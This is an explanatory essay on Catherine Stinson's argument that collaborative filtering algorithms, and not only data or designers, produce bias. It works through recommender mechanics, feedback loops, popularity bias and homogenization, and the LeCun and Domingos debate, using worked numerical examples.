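# Catherine Stinson's "Algorithms are not neutral: Bias in collaborative filtering" (2022)

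## The paper, its target and how collaborative filtering works

A recommender is a computer system that chooses which items (films, books, songs, news articles) to show a user. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which picks items for one user from the recorded behaviour of other users with similar records and ignores what the items contain. Stinson (2022), in *Algorithms are not neutral*, argues that this method itself produces bias. Stinson acknowledges that data and programmers can be biased too, but says that clean data and good intentions would not remove all the bias, and that what remains can further marginalize people who are already marginalized.

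Catherine Stinson is an associate professor of philosophy and computing at Queen's University in Canada, with a master's degree in computer science and a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science, according to the staff page Queen's University's *Catherine Stinson*. Stinson posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 3 May 2021, with the subtitle "Bias in collaborative filtering". The journal *AI and Ethics* published it online in January 2022 and then in volume 2, issue 4, on pages 763–770. The two versions differ in structure and wording. The preprint, *Algorithms are not neutral* (2021), attributes several separate biases to collaborative filtering, among them a tendency to favour what is already popular. A companion paper, Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, dates from January 2022, though Stinson posted it only in May 2025. It deals with the concepts: what "algorithm"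 means, what "bias" means, and where in a system bias can sit. (The title is a slogan that British students shouted in 2020, after an algorithm had set their school-leaving grades.)

Both papers are about whether only data and people can be biased, or algorithms too. Stinson argues against the view that the blame for a biased system belongs to its data or its makers and not to the algorithm itself. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others, has defended this view in public.

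The dispute over whether algorithms are biased depends largely on what "algorithm" means. Stinson defines it as a finite set of rules for carrying out a specific task, which is close to ordinary usage in computer science. The task matters because the same rules can be harmless for one job and unfair for another. A narrower definition, as bare mathematics, makes the charge of bias sound silly, but it doesn't describe anything a company would put to use. A broader one, covering a whole decision system in a police force or hiring department, makes the charge obviously true of some systems and hardly worth a paper. Stinson also separates the location of a bias from the responsibility for it. Programmers with good intentions can still build a biased model, and knowing that a dataset is skewed does not settle whether the people who gathered it were careless. "Biased people" and "biased data" are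 therefore not really competing answers to one question.

### From a table of ratings to a recommendation

Collaborative filtering dates from the early 1990s, when researchers wanted help with overflowing e-mail and online discussion groups. In their survey of the field, *Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2011), Ekstrand, Riedl and Konstan explain that it assumes users who agree about some items will probably agree about others. The oldest automated version compares users with each other and is also the easiest to work through by hand.

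Collaborative filtering starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A filled cell holds a rating, which here means any recorded sign of preference, whether explicit, such as stars or likes, or implicit, such as a click, a purchase or time spent watching. Most cells are blank. Netflix, for example, already had more than 17,000 films when the survey came out, and no subscriber watches more than a small fraction of them. The recommender predicts a user's missing ratings and shows the items with the highest predictions.

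The system needs a measure of similarity between users, and a common choice is the Pearson correlation. For every item that two users have both rated, the system takes the distance of each rating from that user's own average, multiplies the two distances, and adds up the products. It then divides by a scaling factor that keeps the result between −1 (opposite tastes) and 1 (matching tastes). Using distances from the average keeps a harsh rater and a generous rater with the same tastes from appearing dissimilar. Two people who have rated only a couple of the same films can match perfectly by luck, so designers often reduce the similarity score when the overlap is small. Ekstrand and colleagues mention 50 shared items as a useful threshold for giving the score full weight.

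Next the system picks neighbours, the users whose ratings will count. One of the first systems used everybody, but users with low similarity tend to add more noise than information, so most designs keep only the closest ones. The survey recommends 20 to 50 neighbours as a starting point in many domains. The user-based component of LensKit, an open-source toolkit for experiments with recommenders, uses at most 20 neighbours by default and leaves out anyone whose similarity is not positive.

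Then comes the score. Write *u* for the user, *i* for the item, *v* for a neighbour who has rated *i*, *s(u,v)* for the similarity between the two users, and *r(v,i)* for the neighbour's rating. For star ratings the usual rule is a similarity-weighted average:

score(*u*,*i*) = Σ *s(u,v)* · *r(v,i)* ÷ Σ |*s(u,v)*|

The formula multiplies each neighbour's rating by that neighbour's similarity to the user, adds up the results, and divides by the total similarity. Most implementations instead average how far each neighbour's rating is above or below that neighbour's own mean, then add the user's mean, for the same reason as before.

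That rule breaks down for clicks and purchases. The record of a purchase is just a 1, and an average of 1s is 1 for every item, so the scores could not put anything in order. The usual remedy is to drop the division and take a similarity-weighted sum:

score(*u*,*i*) = Σ *s(u,v)* · 1, over the neighbours who clicked on or bought *i*

An item's score is now the combined similarity of the neighbours who chose it. This score can be used to rank items, but it doesn't predict a star rating or anything else in particular. The LensKit toolkit offers both rules for user-based filtering. According to its documentation page *k-NN Collaborative Filtering*, the default is the average for explicit ratings and the sum for implicit ones.

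In an invented example of the two rules, Mira has rated three films, and the system must suggest either film D or film E.

| User | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Film E | Similarity to Mira |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 5 | 3 | 1 | ? | ? | |
| Ana | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | ? | 0.87 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 | ? | 3 | 1.00 |
| Chi | 3 | 2 | 2 | ? | 5 | 0.50 |
| Dov | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | ? | −0.82 |

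Every user in the table has an average rating of 3. Mira's ratings of films A, B and C differ from that average by +2, 0 and −2, and Ben's differ by +1, 0 and −1. Multiplying these differences film by film and adding the products gives 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. Dividing by the scaling factor, √8 × √2 = 4, gives Ben a similarity to Mira of 1.00. Ben uses a narrower range of stars but ranks the films the same way. Dov's similarity is negative, which leaves Ana, Ben and Chi as the neighbours.

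Ana is the only neighbour who has rated film D, so its weighted average is simply her rating: (0.87 × 5) ÷ 0.87 = 5. Film E's weighted average is (1.00 × 3 + 0.50 × 5) ÷ 1.50, or about 3.67. Mira therefore sees film D first, based on one person's rating.

If the system instead ignores the stars and counts each rating as a viewing, with the same neighbours and similarities, film D scores 0.87 and film E scores 1.00 + 0.50 = 1.50, so Mira sees film E first. The average depends on how much the neighbours liked a film, while the sum grows with the number of neighbours who watched it. The example keeps the similarities fixed so that only the rule changes. A system with only viewings would have to compute similarity from those too, and by a standard measure Dov, who liked the film that Mira hated, would be exactly as similar to Mira as Ana is. The example is far too small to show that either rule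 is unfair, but it shows that a designer's choice of rule can change which film is recommended first while the people and their viewing histories stay the same.

After scoring, the system typically removes what the user has already seen, sorts the rest and displays the top of the list. It then adds the user's response to the table. If Mira watches film D and gives it four stars, she and Ana have now both rated four films instead of three, so their similarity changes. Her cell for film E stays blank unless she comes across the film some other way. Training a user-based system involves little more than storing the table, so the new rating can affect the next list.

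Another version of collaborative filtering, called item-based filtering, compares columns instead of rows. It treats two films as similar if the same people like both, and suggests films similar to those the user has liked. It scales better because similarities between items change slowly and the system can compute them in advance.

Matrix factorization does not use neighbours. It gives each user and each item a short list of learned numbers, all of the same length, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If a user's list is (2, 0.5) and a film's is (1.5, 1), the prediction is 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 stars. The numbers have no preset meaning, though one position may end up tracking something like a taste for science fiction. In a popular variant, the system starts with provisional numbers, predicts a rating it already knows, and adjusts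 the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over all the known ratings, usually with a penalty on large numbers so that it does not simply memorize the known ratings. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, judged the technique superior to classic neighbour methods based on results from the Netflix Prize, a competition with a million-dollar award for improving the company's film predictions by 10%. Matrix factorization still counts as collaborative filtering because it learns about films only from users' ratings.

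### Selection bias, missing ratings and unfairness

All these methods treat the filled cells as a sample. Ekstrand and colleagues imagine a complete table containing every user's true preference for every item, of which the system has only a small and somewhat noisy part. The reliability of its predictions depends on how those cells, rather than others, came to be filled.

Selection bias is the distortion that arises when the cases in a dataset are not a random sample of the population. Stinson gives the example of researchers who pin the sign-up sheet for a survey near the top of a bulletin board. Tall people can reach it more easily, so the survey includes too many of them, and any result related to height may be misleading. This can happen even when every answer is truthful and correctly recorded.

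For ratings, the matching question is why the blanks are blank. In *Algorithms are not neutral*, "missing at random" is the assumption that no bias governs which items have ratings and which do not. Suppose a teacher drops a pile of marked exams in a puddle and loses a few. The average of the surviving papers is still a fair estimate for the class. If the weakest students had stayed at home instead, the average would come out too high, and no amount of careful marking would put it right. (Statisticians usually call the puddle case "missing *completely* at random" and keep the shorter phrase for a weaker condition, under which the data in hand may explain the gaps.)

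Ratings are seldom a random sample, because people mostly watch films they expect to enjoy and the recommender influences which films they come across. *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction*, a 2020 journal paper, points out that the algorithm filters what people see, and that people then choose, far from randomly, which of those items to label. A system that learns from such responses therefore lacks the random sample on which the standard guarantees about learning from data depend.

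So far "bias" has had only its statistical sense, a systematic gap between a measurement or sample and what it should represent, which implies no blame. In their 1996 paper "Bias in Computer Systems", Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished this from bias of moral import, which is systematic and unfair discrimination against individuals or groups. By their definition, a system discriminates unfairly if it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. Stinson's thesis needs both senses. She has to show that someone unfairly loses something because a list of recommendations is skewed, since the skew alone is not an injustice.

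Alphabetical order illustrates the difference. Stinson calculated from the 2000 US census that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people, so sorting by name also roughly sorts by race. Stinson once supervised an exam in the hall for the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students with surnames beginning with Z were Asian. The room was a badly skewed sample of the class, but nobody was worse off for sitting there, because it had the same lighting, desks and paper as every other hall. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area also assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically, and then could not hire teachers fast enough. The classes at the end of the alphabet were left without a teacher, and pupils with surnames beginning with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started school two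 weeks late.

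## How a recommender can bias the data it learns from

The alphabetical classes in Toronto did harm because teachers were scarce. In a recommender, places near the top of the list are scarce. A service with 17,000 films may show a user twenty of them, and most users will never look for the rest. *Algorithms are not neutral* describes five faults in how collaborative filtering fills those places: selection bias, the cold-start problem, popularity bias, over-specialization and homogenization. Selection bias comes first because it contributes to most of the others.

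### The ratings a system never collects

A recommender influences what people watch, so its current predictions help determine which ratings it receives next. A film with a low predicted score isn't recommended and collects no new ratings, so it keeps the low score even if that score was wrong.

Suppose 60% of viewers would like film A and 60% would like film B. Ten people see each film, and by chance 6 like A and 5 like B. Because A has the better record, the recommender shows A, and not B, to the next 100 users. About 60 of them will like it, bringing A's record to about 66 likes from 110 viewings, or the correct 60%. B's record is still 5 likes from 10, so the system underrates B by ten percentage points and will continue to do so because nobody is watching it.

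Everyone in this example rated truthfully, and the first twenty viewings were a fair sample. The error lasts because of the rule for choosing what to show. The rule lets overrated films be corrected but not underrated ones, because an underrated film doesn't get the viewings that would correct its rating. If A had started with a lucky 8 likes from 10, the next 100 viewings would have brought it down to about 68 from 110, or 62%.

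Now suppose the system assigns films at random to 10 of the 100 users, five to each film. The expected record is 63 likes from 105 viewings for A and 8 from 15 for B. B's estimate has risen only from 50% to 53%, but that is in the right direction. The viewers lose nothing here, since the films are equally good. If B were worse, five people would have watched a worse film than necessary, so a company has some reason not to run the experiment.

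Users also bias the data by choosing which items to rate. Marlin and colleagues (2007), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, collected a random sample of ratings from users of an online radio service and compared it with ratings of songs that users had picked. The two sets had markedly different properties. Many users also said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. So even a system that showed every song equally often would collect unrepresentative ratings, because of users' choices rather than the algorithm.

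The cold-start problem is harder to blame on anybody's behaviour. Collaborative filtering cannot recommend a new film because the film has no ratings to average or add up. Fixing the dataset, a proposed remedy for bias, would help little here, since even a complete and accurate record of what everyone watched before the film's release would contain nothing about it. Stinson calls the problem an unintended side effect of the design, which seems right because it follows directly from ignoring what items contain.

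To avoid ignoring a new film, a recommender can use its genre, cast or description until ratings arrive. But designers often train these cold-start systems to reproduce the behaviour of a collaborative filter on older items. *On Inherited Popularity Bias in Cold-Start Item Recommendation* (Meehan and Pauwels, 2025) shows that such systems can inherit the filter's tendency to favour popular items along with its useful knowledge, so the new film's score may be skewed.

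### Popular books and narrow lists

Popularity bias means recommending popular items more often than their popularity or their usefulness to the user warrants. Stinson's example is a reader of medieval Persian medical texts. Suppose this reader has ten equally similar neighbours. Eight of them own a picture book that 80% of all users own, and four own a second medieval medical text that only 0.1% of all users own. The similarity-weighted sum, the usual rule for purchases, in effect counts the owners, so it ranks the picture book above the medical text by 8 to 4.

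Yet the eight owners of the picture book tell the system nothing about this particular reader, because any ten users picked at random would include about eight owners. Ten random users would include, on average, 0.01 owners of the medical text, so finding four is very informative. Dividing each item's share among the neighbours by its share among all users brings this out:

picture book: 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1

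medical text: 0.4 ÷ 0.001 = 400

The neighbours are 400 times as likely as users in general to own the medical text, and exactly as likely to own the picture book. The two rules rank the books in opposite orders from the same data. This is probably the clearest illustration of Stinson's point, since more accurate purchase records would not change how they are summed.

But division has its own problems. If one of the ten neighbours owns a pamphlet that only one user in 100,000 owns, the pamphlet scores 0.1 ÷ 0.00001 = 10,000 and ranks first because of one person. The picture book may also be a reasonable suggestion, since something that four people in five have bought is a fairly safe guess for a stranger. Cañamares and Castells (2018), in *Should I Follow the Crowd?*, derived the conditions under which recommending by popularity works well or badly, so a system that favours popular items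 is biased only if it favours them beyond the point where doing so helps.

The usual way of testing recommenders makes it hard to see where that point lies. Researchers hide some of the recorded ratings and check whether the system recommends the hidden items. Most ratings are of popular items, so most of the hidden ratings are too, and a system that favors popular items will do well on the test. Cañamares and Castells built a crowdsourced dataset without the usual biases and found contradictions between the accuracy a standard test would give and the accuracy measured on the unbiased data. A designer could therefore choose the more biased of two systems in good faith because it scored better.

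Over-specialization means offering users a much narrower range of items than they would like. Stinson treats it as a matter of variance, or spread, rather than statistical bias. In Stinson's example, a sample of people can have an average height of 170 cm either because their heights vary around that figure or because they are all 170 cm tall.

A recommender can get the average right and the spread wrong in the same way. Take a user who likes both thrillers and documentaries but likes thrillers slightly more, and suppose the system correctly predicts 4.5 stars for the good thrillers and 4.3 for the good documentaries. It sorts by score. If the catalogue has ten good thrillers, they fill the first ten places, and a user who would have been happiest with a mixture sees no documentaries at all. Every prediction was accurate. (In news and politics people often call the result a "filter bubble".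 The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a literature review, warns that public debate doesn't always use such terms in line with the research.)

Homogenization is a fall over time in the variety of items that the system recommends across all its users. It does not follow from over-specialization, because users could each have a narrow list but, if no two lists were alike, the system would still recommend many different items. Homogenization can also occur without over-specialization, for example if everyone ends up with the same ten very varied films. Stinson expects homogenization because of the cold-start problem and popularity bias. New items drop out of sight, while popular ones gain more ratings, which make them even easier to recommend.

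### The same loop in other filters

The example of films A and B did not depend on neighbours or similarity scores, so Stinson extends the claim about selection bias to all iterative information filtering. This covers any system that uses a model to select items for a user and repeatedly updates the model from the user's responses. One example is a search engine that learns from clicks. Stinson mentions the "winner-take-all" effect, in which users click the top result largely because it is at the top, and their clicks help keep it there.

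Nasraoui and Shafto (2016), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle*, put this loop into mathematical form. Write *h* for the system's current hypothesis about what the user finds relevant. The probability that item *x* comes up next is

*p(x|h)* = (1 − ε) · *p*seen*(x|h)* + ε · *q(x)*

*q(x)* is an unbiased draw from everything available, and *p*seen*(x|h)* is the filter's choice, which favours items in proportion to their predicted relevance. ε is the weight on the unbiased draws. In the film example, the filter always picked the film with the highest predicted relevance, and ε was 0 at first and 0.1 once the system had set aside ten users. With such a filter and ε at 0, the system never shows items it predicts to be irrelevant, so it can discover mistakes only about items it predicted to be relevant. Nasraoui and Shafto compare this to confirmation bias in people,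 and they use the term "blind spot" for the set of items that the user is unlikely to see.

Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto (2018) then tested the idea by simulation in *Iterated Algorithmic Bias in the Interactive Machine Learning Process of Information Filtering*. They generated 2,000 artificial items, half of which a simulated user liked. Each item had two numerical features, and the liked and disliked items formed two slightly overlapping clouds. A simple classifier started with 100 labelled items of each kind and had to learn the boundary between the clouds. In each of 200 rounds, it picked an item, the user labelled the item truthfully, and the classifier updated itself. The researchers ran the process 40 times for each of three ways of picking: the item most likely to be relevant (a filter), the item the classifier was least sure about (active learning, a standard technique for training accurate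 models with few labels), or an item at random.

The number of test items that the classifier predicted to be relevant converged on the correct figure with random picking and active learning, but fell further and further below it with the filter. The difference between start and finish was 1.96 standard deviations for the filter and practically zero for the other two. The filter also increased inequality in the predicted relevance of items, though only slightly in absolute terms.

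The follow-up, *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction*, repeated the design with real ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site whose data many researchers use. The classifier predicted from a film's genres whether one user, who had rated more than 2,300 films, would give it more than three stars. The blind spot here was the set of liked films that the classifier gave less than a 50% chance of being relevant. The table shows how much the blind spot changed over the 200 rounds, in standard deviations, with a plus sign meaning that it grew.

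| Item shown next | Artificial data | MovieLens user |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to be relevant | +1.22 | +1.89 |
| Least certain | +0.47 | −0.66 |
| Random | +0.40 (not significant) | −0.16 (not significant) |

The researchers repeated the MovieLens runs with seven other very active users. Only the filter enlarged the blind spot for all eight users, by between 0.7 and 1.89 standard deviations. On the artificial data, they also varied how often the user responded. When the user labelled only half of the items, the filter's blind spot grew by 0.8 instead of 1.22. When the user labelled one in a hundred, it didn't grow, which is unsurprising, since the classifier then received only about two new labels in the whole run. More feedback therefore made the filter's blind spot larger, the opposite of what one would want from a system that learns.

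However, a small change can look large when measured in standard deviations. On the artificial data, the blind spot started at about 7 of 200 liked items and, according to the 2020 paper, was 4% under the filter, or about 8 items. The effect was very consistent but tiny. On MovieLens, the blind spot covered 75% of the liked test films. Some of that may reflect a weak classifier rather than the feedback loop, because genre is a poor guide to whether someone will like a particular film.

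These experiments also do not test Stinson's main target, collaborative filtering, because they simulate one user at a time and predict from the content of the items. They therefore cannot show popularity bias or homogenization, both of which need many users. They do support the broader claim about iterative filtering, because the simulated user answers truthfully and has fixed tastes, and the three conditions differ only in how the algorithm picks the next item.

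### Whether recommendations narrow what people choose

Homogenization is the hardest of the five claims to test because it concerns a whole catalogue over a long time. Stinson calls the evidence scattered and takes some of it from academic publishing, where citations are public. In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, Evans (2008) used a database of 34 million articles, with citations from 1945 to 2005 and online availability from 1998 to 2005. As more journal issues came online, researchers cited newer articles, and they cited fewer different articles and journals.

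According to *Electronic Journals and Changes in Scholarly Article Seeking and Reading Patterns* (2008), Evans's explanation was that researchers were searching more and browsing less, so they no longer stumbled on marginally relevant articles, and that they could follow links to see what others were citing. Evans did not blame recommenders, and Google Scholar opened only in late 2004, at the end of the period Evans studied. Stinson's other source, a 2019 study by West, does concern Google Scholar. Stinson reports it as finding that, since the service appeared, more citations have gone to the top 5% of papers and a smaller proportion of papers have been cited at all. This evidence is more relevant to recommenders, although a before-and-after comparison can't separate Google Scholar's effect from those of other changes in publishing.

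Other researchers dispute the trend. Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007*, replied to Evans that both the proportion of uncited papers and the concentration of citations were falling. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, also found a decline in concentration. They attribute it mainly to a drop in the number of uncited articles, which they explain by the growing role of Asia and Europe in research.

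The two sides partly measured different things. Evans related citation habits to how much of a journal was online, while the critics measured the overall trend. Online search could narrow what people cite even as the growth of research in Asia widens it by more. A fall in uncited papers is also little evidence about the share of citations going to the top 5%. But the critics' results conflict with the second half of West's finding, unless the studies counted differently. Their results also make it hard to argue that citations as a whole have become more concentrated. The citation record supports homogenization only weakly, and only indirectly because it mostly concerns search engines and hyperlinks.

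Simulations of recommenders give the claim better support. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, found that feedback loops made users' choices more alike and that users lost utility as a result, some more than others. The loops also amplified the effect of recommendations on how consumption was spread across items. This is a separate effect, since two systems could make users' choices equally alike while spreading consumption across the catalogue quite differently. "Homogenization" can therefore mean that users' choices become more alike or that consumption concentrates on a few popular items, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

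Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, tested collaborative filtering. They ran eight personalized algorithms, including the user-based neighbour method and two kinds of matrix factorization, on four datasets of films, music and consumer products. In each round, every simulated user received a list of 30 items, picked one at random and rated it about four stars. The researchers then added the new ratings to the data and retrained the algorithm before the next round.

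Almost every algorithm reduced the variety of recommendations across all users, which the researchers call somewhat paradoxical in systems meant to cater to individual tastes. Popularity bias also grew. On Epinions, a dataset of product reviews, each round added 8,485 ratings to 8,462 items, so random recommendations would have raised the average item's popularity by about one rating per round. The popularity of the items the real algorithms recommended rose noticeably faster.

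Some of this effect comes from how the simulation is set up. The simulated users find items only through the recommender, whereas real users also hear about films from friends and critics. The simulated users also like nearly everything they pick, so popular items never get the bad reviews that might limit their popularity. Holzleitner and colleagues accept that the loop may be stronger or weaker in practice. An earlier simulation by Zhang and colleagues, which Holzleitner and colleagues review, suggests that the degree of reliance matters, because the more heavily users depended on recommendations, the less diverse their consumption became, even though the items suited them better.

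Within each dataset, though, the eight algorithms behaved differently, even with the same starting ratings and the same kind of simulated user. Two linear models, EASE and SLIM, were among the most accurate but could end up recommending a shrinking part of the catalogue, so that some items were recommended to no one. The neighbour method and a neural model called Mult-VAE recommended far more of the catalogue with medium to high accuracy. Another neural model, NeuMF, steadily increased the variety of its recommendations on the smallest film dataset, with some loss of accuracy.

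## Whether the bias comes from the data or from the algorithm

Holzleitner and colleagues' eight algorithms produced different recommendations from the same ratings, which suggests that the choice of algorithm matters. But all eight learned from data in which a few items had many ratings and most had few, and several prominent AI researchers would say that the bias starts with that imbalance.

### The case for blaming the data

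In *Algorithms are not neutral*, Stinson quotes a December 2019 tweet by Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Facebook, stating that learning algorithms are not themselves biased. LeCun was recommending a New York Times article by Sendhil Mullainathan, who argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) quoted LeCun's comment on the article, "Bias in data can be fixed."

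LeCun returned to the subject in June 2020 because of PULSE, a program that takes a blurred picture of a face and generates a sharp face that fits it. PULSE turned a blurred but recognizable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. It did the same to Muhammad Ali and gave Samuel L. Jackson blonde hair, according to VentureBeat. LeCun replied that machine-learning systems "are biased when data is biased". PULSE's face generator had learned mostly from pictures of white people, and LeCun said the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

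Other researchers objected, among them Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, and LeCun then qualified the remark. In the exchange, which Andrey Kurenkov collected for the online magazine The Gradient, LeCun lists five possible sources of social bias: the data, the features a system uses, the design of the model, the objective function (the quantity that training tries to maximize or minimize) and how people deploy the system. He argued that data is the main source because modern networks learn their own features from raw input. He also argued that choosing one standard kind of image model over another would not make a system intrinsically biased towards certain types of people.

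Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, conceded less. In The Spectator's *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020), he called algorithms "mathematically incapable of bias". He accepted that data and data scientists can be biased, and that a programmer can make an algorithm do almost anything. But he thought standard learning algorithms could no more be racist than the formula *y* = *ax* + *b*, because they are formulas that make no reference to race or gender. In his view, "debiasing" them would therefore mean adding a bias in favour of some group and making them worse at their tasks.

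This argument is stronger than it may sound when applied to collaborative filtering. The similarity-weighted sum uses the same arithmetic for every user, and the table of ratings has no column for race or gender. The algorithm recommends a picture book to the reader of medieval Persian medical texts because 80% of users own it. If 80% owned the medical text and 0.1% owned the picture book, the same sum would rank the picture book low instead. Since the direction of the unfairness depends on the data, it seems reasonable to blame the data.

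Stinson's own explanations appear to support the critics' view that this is just another case of biased data. *Algorithms are not neutral* traces the cold-start problem and popularity bias to the uneven distribution of ratings across items. If every item had the same number of ratings, there would be no popular items to over-recommend and no new items to ignore.

One reply is that, by the same test, the rule also contributes to the bias. If we keep the ratings but divide each book's share among the neighbours by its share among all users, the medical text comes first. The result depends on both the data and the rule, so showing that it depends on the data doesn't show that the rule plays no part. Treating all groups alike is also a weaker defence than it looks, because a rule that always favours whatever is most common would favour whichever group was largest and would always be worse for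 the small ones.

PULSE is a good example of an algorithm adding to the bias in its data, even though LeCun chose it to make the opposite point. Suppose that 80 of every 100 faces that fit a certain blurred image are white and 20 are Black. A program that always returns the most common type will return a white face every time, while one that picks a fitting face at random will return a Black face about one time in five. Both programs have the same skewed data, but the first raises the share of white faces from 80% to 100%.

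*Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) compares PULSE with posterior sampling, which draws possible images in proportion to their probability, on pictures of cats and dogs. PULSE made errors on almost all the cats in one test and almost all the dogs in another, and was clearly biased towards the majority. Posterior sampling was relatively balanced. The artist Mario Klingemann also got more non-white faces from the blurred Obama picture by starting the search from different random points, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. But LeCun was also partly right. PULSE's developers also blamed imbalanced data. According to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, they retrained it on more varied faces and measured its racial accuracy at 79% to 90%.

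### Uneven data, bad samples and data the recommender has shaped

People use "biased data" to describe several problems that need different remedies. Suppose a bookshop has a complete and accurate record of every purchase, and a picture book outsells a medical text by 800 to 1. The record is uneven because people's tastes are uneven, and the shop could only make it even by falsifying it.

Now suppose the shop records only purchases made with a loyalty card, and readers of medical texts rarely carry one. This record is a bad sample that understates demand for the medical text, so the shop should find the missing purchases. Stinson agrees that if biased data collection is the only problem, adding examples from the excluded groups is the right solution.

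Or suppose the shop's recommender never shows the medical text, so few customers find out about it. The record then accurately shows what people bought but is a poor guide to what they would have bought. Collecting more purchase data won't help while the recommender keeps influencing what people buy. The shop has to change the algorithm, for example by having it show some books at random.

"Bias in data can be fixed" is good advice for the loyalty cards but much less useful for the other two records, which matter most to Stinson's argument. *Algorithms are not neutral* maintains that the feedback problem arises even if the initial ratings are missing at random, as it did for films A and B.

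Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, classify sampling bias as a property of the data and say that it is technically not algorithmic bias. They make an exception for active learning, in which an algorithm guides what goes into its own training data, but consider active learning rare in practice. Recommenders are common, and they also guide what goes into their own training data, though usually without anyone intending it. By the same reasoning, some of the sampling bias in a recommender's data is algorithmic.

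### Unfair results from complete data

In the companion paper, Stinson looks for cases of bias where nothing is wrong with the data. The simplest is alphabetical order in the Toronto schools. The school boards had a complete and correct list of surnames, so "fixing the dataset" would have meant forcing people to change their surnames, which Stinson points out would violate their human rights. The boards could more easily have changed the rule, for instance by drawing lots.

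The British school grades of 2020 are a less clear case. Officials used an algorithm to adjust teachers' grades in line with each school's past exam results. The data included every school's record, and Stinson thinks exam results are arguably less biased than teachers' grades. But if a school had never had a pupil with an A*, the highest grade, the model could not predict one for any pupil there, however good their own record. Stinson objects only to how tightly the model tied individual pupils to their school's history, not to using that history.

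The most mathematical of Stinson's cases comes from a 2021 paper by Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala on *k*-means, a standard method for sorting data points into *k* clusters. The method places *k* centres to minimise the total distance between the points and their nearest centres. If one group is large and spread out and another is small and far away, two centres can both end up inside the large group.

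An invented example with two clinics on a straight road shows why. The large group has 49 people at kilometre 0 and 49 at kilometre 10. The small group has 2 people at kilometre 20.

| Clinics at | Total distance | Average, large group | Average, small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| km 0 and km 10 | 20 km | 0 km | 10 km |
| km 5 and km 20 | 490 km | 5 km | 0 km |

Minimizing the total distance favours clinics at kilometres 0 and 10, which leaves the small group with all the travelling. Standard *k*-means minimizes the total of the squared distances, but the result here is the same, with a total of 200 against 2,450. Everyone is in the data, at the correct location, and counts once. Ghadiri and colleagues changed the objective function so that, in their example, each group gets its own centre.

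LeCun's remedy for such cases was to equalize how often each category appears in training. It also works in the road example. If each person in the small group counts 49 times, the totals become 980 km with clinics at kilometres 0 and 10 and 490 km with clinics at kilometres 5 and 20, so the choice switches to the second pair. But counting a person 49 times is the same calculation as multiplying that person's distance by 49 in the objective function, so this kind of repair can be described as a change to either the data or the algorithm. One of the researchers who answered LeCun on Twitter made the same point, that equalizing is "also an algorithmic choice".

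Equalizing also requires knowing whom to count more. Sara Hooker raised this in a 2021 article, "Moving beyond 'algorithmic bias is a data problem'". According to the summary in *Bias in the Machine?*, Hooker argues that designers must know in advance which sensitive attributes are behind the harm, and must have complete and reliable labels for them. They rarely have either, and a table of clicks doesn't contain such labels.

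Hooker also argues that the model's design, the measure of error, the training method and the settings all reflect a preference about how the finished model should behave. According to Stinson, Hooker thinks most people in machine learning would find this familiar if the topic were accuracy on test data instead of bias. Stinson's main example of such a preference is maximizing average accuracy. That makes sense when most people are near the middle of a distribution, but less so when the distribution has several clusters or a long tail, and ratings usually have a very long tail.

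### How much depends on the word "algorithm"

Domingos and Stinson disagree partly because Domingos uses "algorithm" to mean a mathematical procedure, while Stinson uses it to mean a set of rules that someone has chosen for a task. The statistician Andrew Gelman responded to Domingos in a blog post, *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*, pointing out that if *x* is biased, *ax* + *b* will be too, and that the structure and inputs of real algorithms come from human choices. A commenter added that "algorithm" can mean either the procedure that trains a model or the trained model itself. In matrix factorization, the procedure repeatedly adjusts numbers to reduce the error, and the model is the resulting lists of numbers. Nobody in this dispute denies that a trained model can be biased.

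Bridewell and colleagues set out the data view as a syllogism: algorithms are mathematical abstractions, mathematical abstractions cannot be biased, and therefore algorithms cannot be biased. But many AI researchers also believe that people are, in effect, algorithms. Domingos, for example, has argued that the human brain runs a single master algorithm for learning. Together these beliefs imply that people cannot be biased, which is absurd. Bridewell and colleagues avoid this conclusion by weakening the premise: general learning algorithms are not *societally* biased before they are exposed to data. Stinson could probably accept that without giving up much, since a formula doesn't treat anyone unfairly until someone uses it.

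Stinson distinguishes where a bias is located from who is responsible for it, so finding the bias in the data does not excuse the designers. Some of the heated disagreement also comes from assuming that it does. For example, the smartphone app Street Bump detected bumps in the road during car journeys and reported them to the system that allocated road repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones and so sent in more reports. We can say that the bias was in the data and still ask whether the designers should have foreseen it.

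LeCun thought that the choice among standard image models mattered little compared with the data. Researchers can test whether the same is true of recommenders by first changing only the algorithm, then only the ratings.

### The same ratings with different settings

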